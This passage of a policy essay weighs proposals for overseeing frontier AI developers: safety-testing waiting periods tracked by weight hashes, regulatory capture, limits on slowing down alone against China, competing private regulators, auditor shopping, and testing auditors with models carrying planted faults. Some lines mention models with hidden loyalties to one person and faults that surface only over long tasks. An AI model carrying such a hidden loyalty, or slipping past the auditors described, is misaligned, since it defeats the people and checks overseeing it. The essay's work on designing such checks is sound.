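However, the waiting period may do little to slow AI down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slower development could gain an extra year or two.

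Someone would also have to check that developers waited. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait. Without that comparison, a developer could make ten small improvements in a row and claim that none was large enough to count.

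In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to deal with a particular incident, and a higher body would then confirm or cancel the permission. This is useful because the new model may fix a fault in an old one that is already doing harm. A fixed period may still be too short for some faults to show. As annawang points out, more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise in long tasks or when many copies work together.

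### Who would be captured

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) explain in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he means giant companies can afford such rules but start-ups cannot. Sacks argues that a big laboratory can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small models that businesses customise.

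Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, so a firm that adapts a small model for its accounts department would pay nothing. A newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually have to comply, but by then it would be spending so much on training that a few evaluators would add little to its costs. Sacks's objection would be stronger if Congress later lowered the thresholds, which the leading companies might well encourage it to do.

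A more serious danger is capture in the usual sense, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Regulators would depend on a few developers for data, access and probably staff. Banking, which Amodei uses as a model, provides an example of the danger. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their own bosses.

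Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the requirements would be easy to evade. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who would audit the risk reports and judge whether they were good enough. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He also notes that companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, because they have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees 90 per cent of a company's work may be very useful, but the company can choose which 10 per cent to withhold.

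Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both measures make capture less damaging. If federal regulators became too friendly with developers, California could still impose its own tests, and an injured patient could still sue. But states and courts could only add restrictions, so a developer that the federal regulator wrongly blocked would have no other regulator to turn to, as in the example of the shared gatekeeper.

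### How far one country can slow down

Common limits in the United States would not bind China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

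ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about what one country can do. Chinese developers progress partly by following the Americans, for example by training their models on American models' answers and copying methods that have already worked. Without this help, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

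If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could probably absorb the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate, but even on ChinaTalk's figures the country could not slow down for many years without an agreement. The disagreement with Lifland is therefore mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe, which nobody knows.

For now, Amodei's principles are voluntary. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have minded. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and no law requires competitors to match it. Some politicians want to go much further, including Representative Greg Casar, who is quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls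 for AI Slowdown* (2026). He wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has drafted a bill with Senator Sanders.

International promises are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

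The alerts could still help somebody connect odd cases from different countries. But the signatories have not agreed on what anyone must do in response, so a developer that receives an alert has the same reasons to keep going as before.

### Auditors who compete for clients

Government testers may struggle to keep up with technology that changes within months. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving much of the work to competing private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of dangerous medical advice, and license several firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to choose and hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The government would check the results and take away the licence of any firm whose clients did badly.

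This is a clever answer to the knowledge problem because officials would not have to know which test works best. The private regulators would try different tests, and those that chose badly would lose business or their licences. Different tests would also miss different faults. However, the government can judge results only if it can observe them. It could count cases of bad medical advice within months, but a firm that was careless about engineered viruses might have a perfect record until the first outbreak.

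Illinois has adopted a simpler scheme. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. A yearly audit should discourage a company from ignoring its own safety rules for long. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a yearly auditor could arrive after two versions of a model had reached the public. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would work with their clients all year and could order changes, whereas an auditor mainly reports its findings.

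Both schemes could fail if developers choose auditors for leniency. Suppose there are five auditors, and each would wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the auditors judged independently, a developer that could try them one after another without disclosing refusals would get approval for 67 per cent of its dangerous models (1 − 0.8⁵). The safeguard would have become a polyarchy, in which any one approval is enough. This would happen even if all five auditors were honest, and those that wanted repeat business would also have a reason to be lenient.

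An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

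The same changes would be easy to write into an AI law, though repeating a safety test on a frontier model is harder than taking a second sample from a chimney. There are also few qualified auditors, so the same firm would soon return to the same developer. If most auditors used the same AI models to help with their tests, random assignment would not make their judgements independent.

The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Separating assessment from the power to suspend makes sense, because assessors would not have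 to worry about the politics of a shutdown. But a hidden loyalty might sit harmlessly in a model for years, and a company's lawyers could argue that the risk was not "imminent".

Any of these laws would work better if the government also tested the auditors. It could give them models in which researchers had planted faults, such as a loyalty to one person or a habit of recommending the wrong painkiller. An auditor that found nine out of ten would keep its licence. If it found only three, the government would ask whether developers were hiring it because it missed faults.
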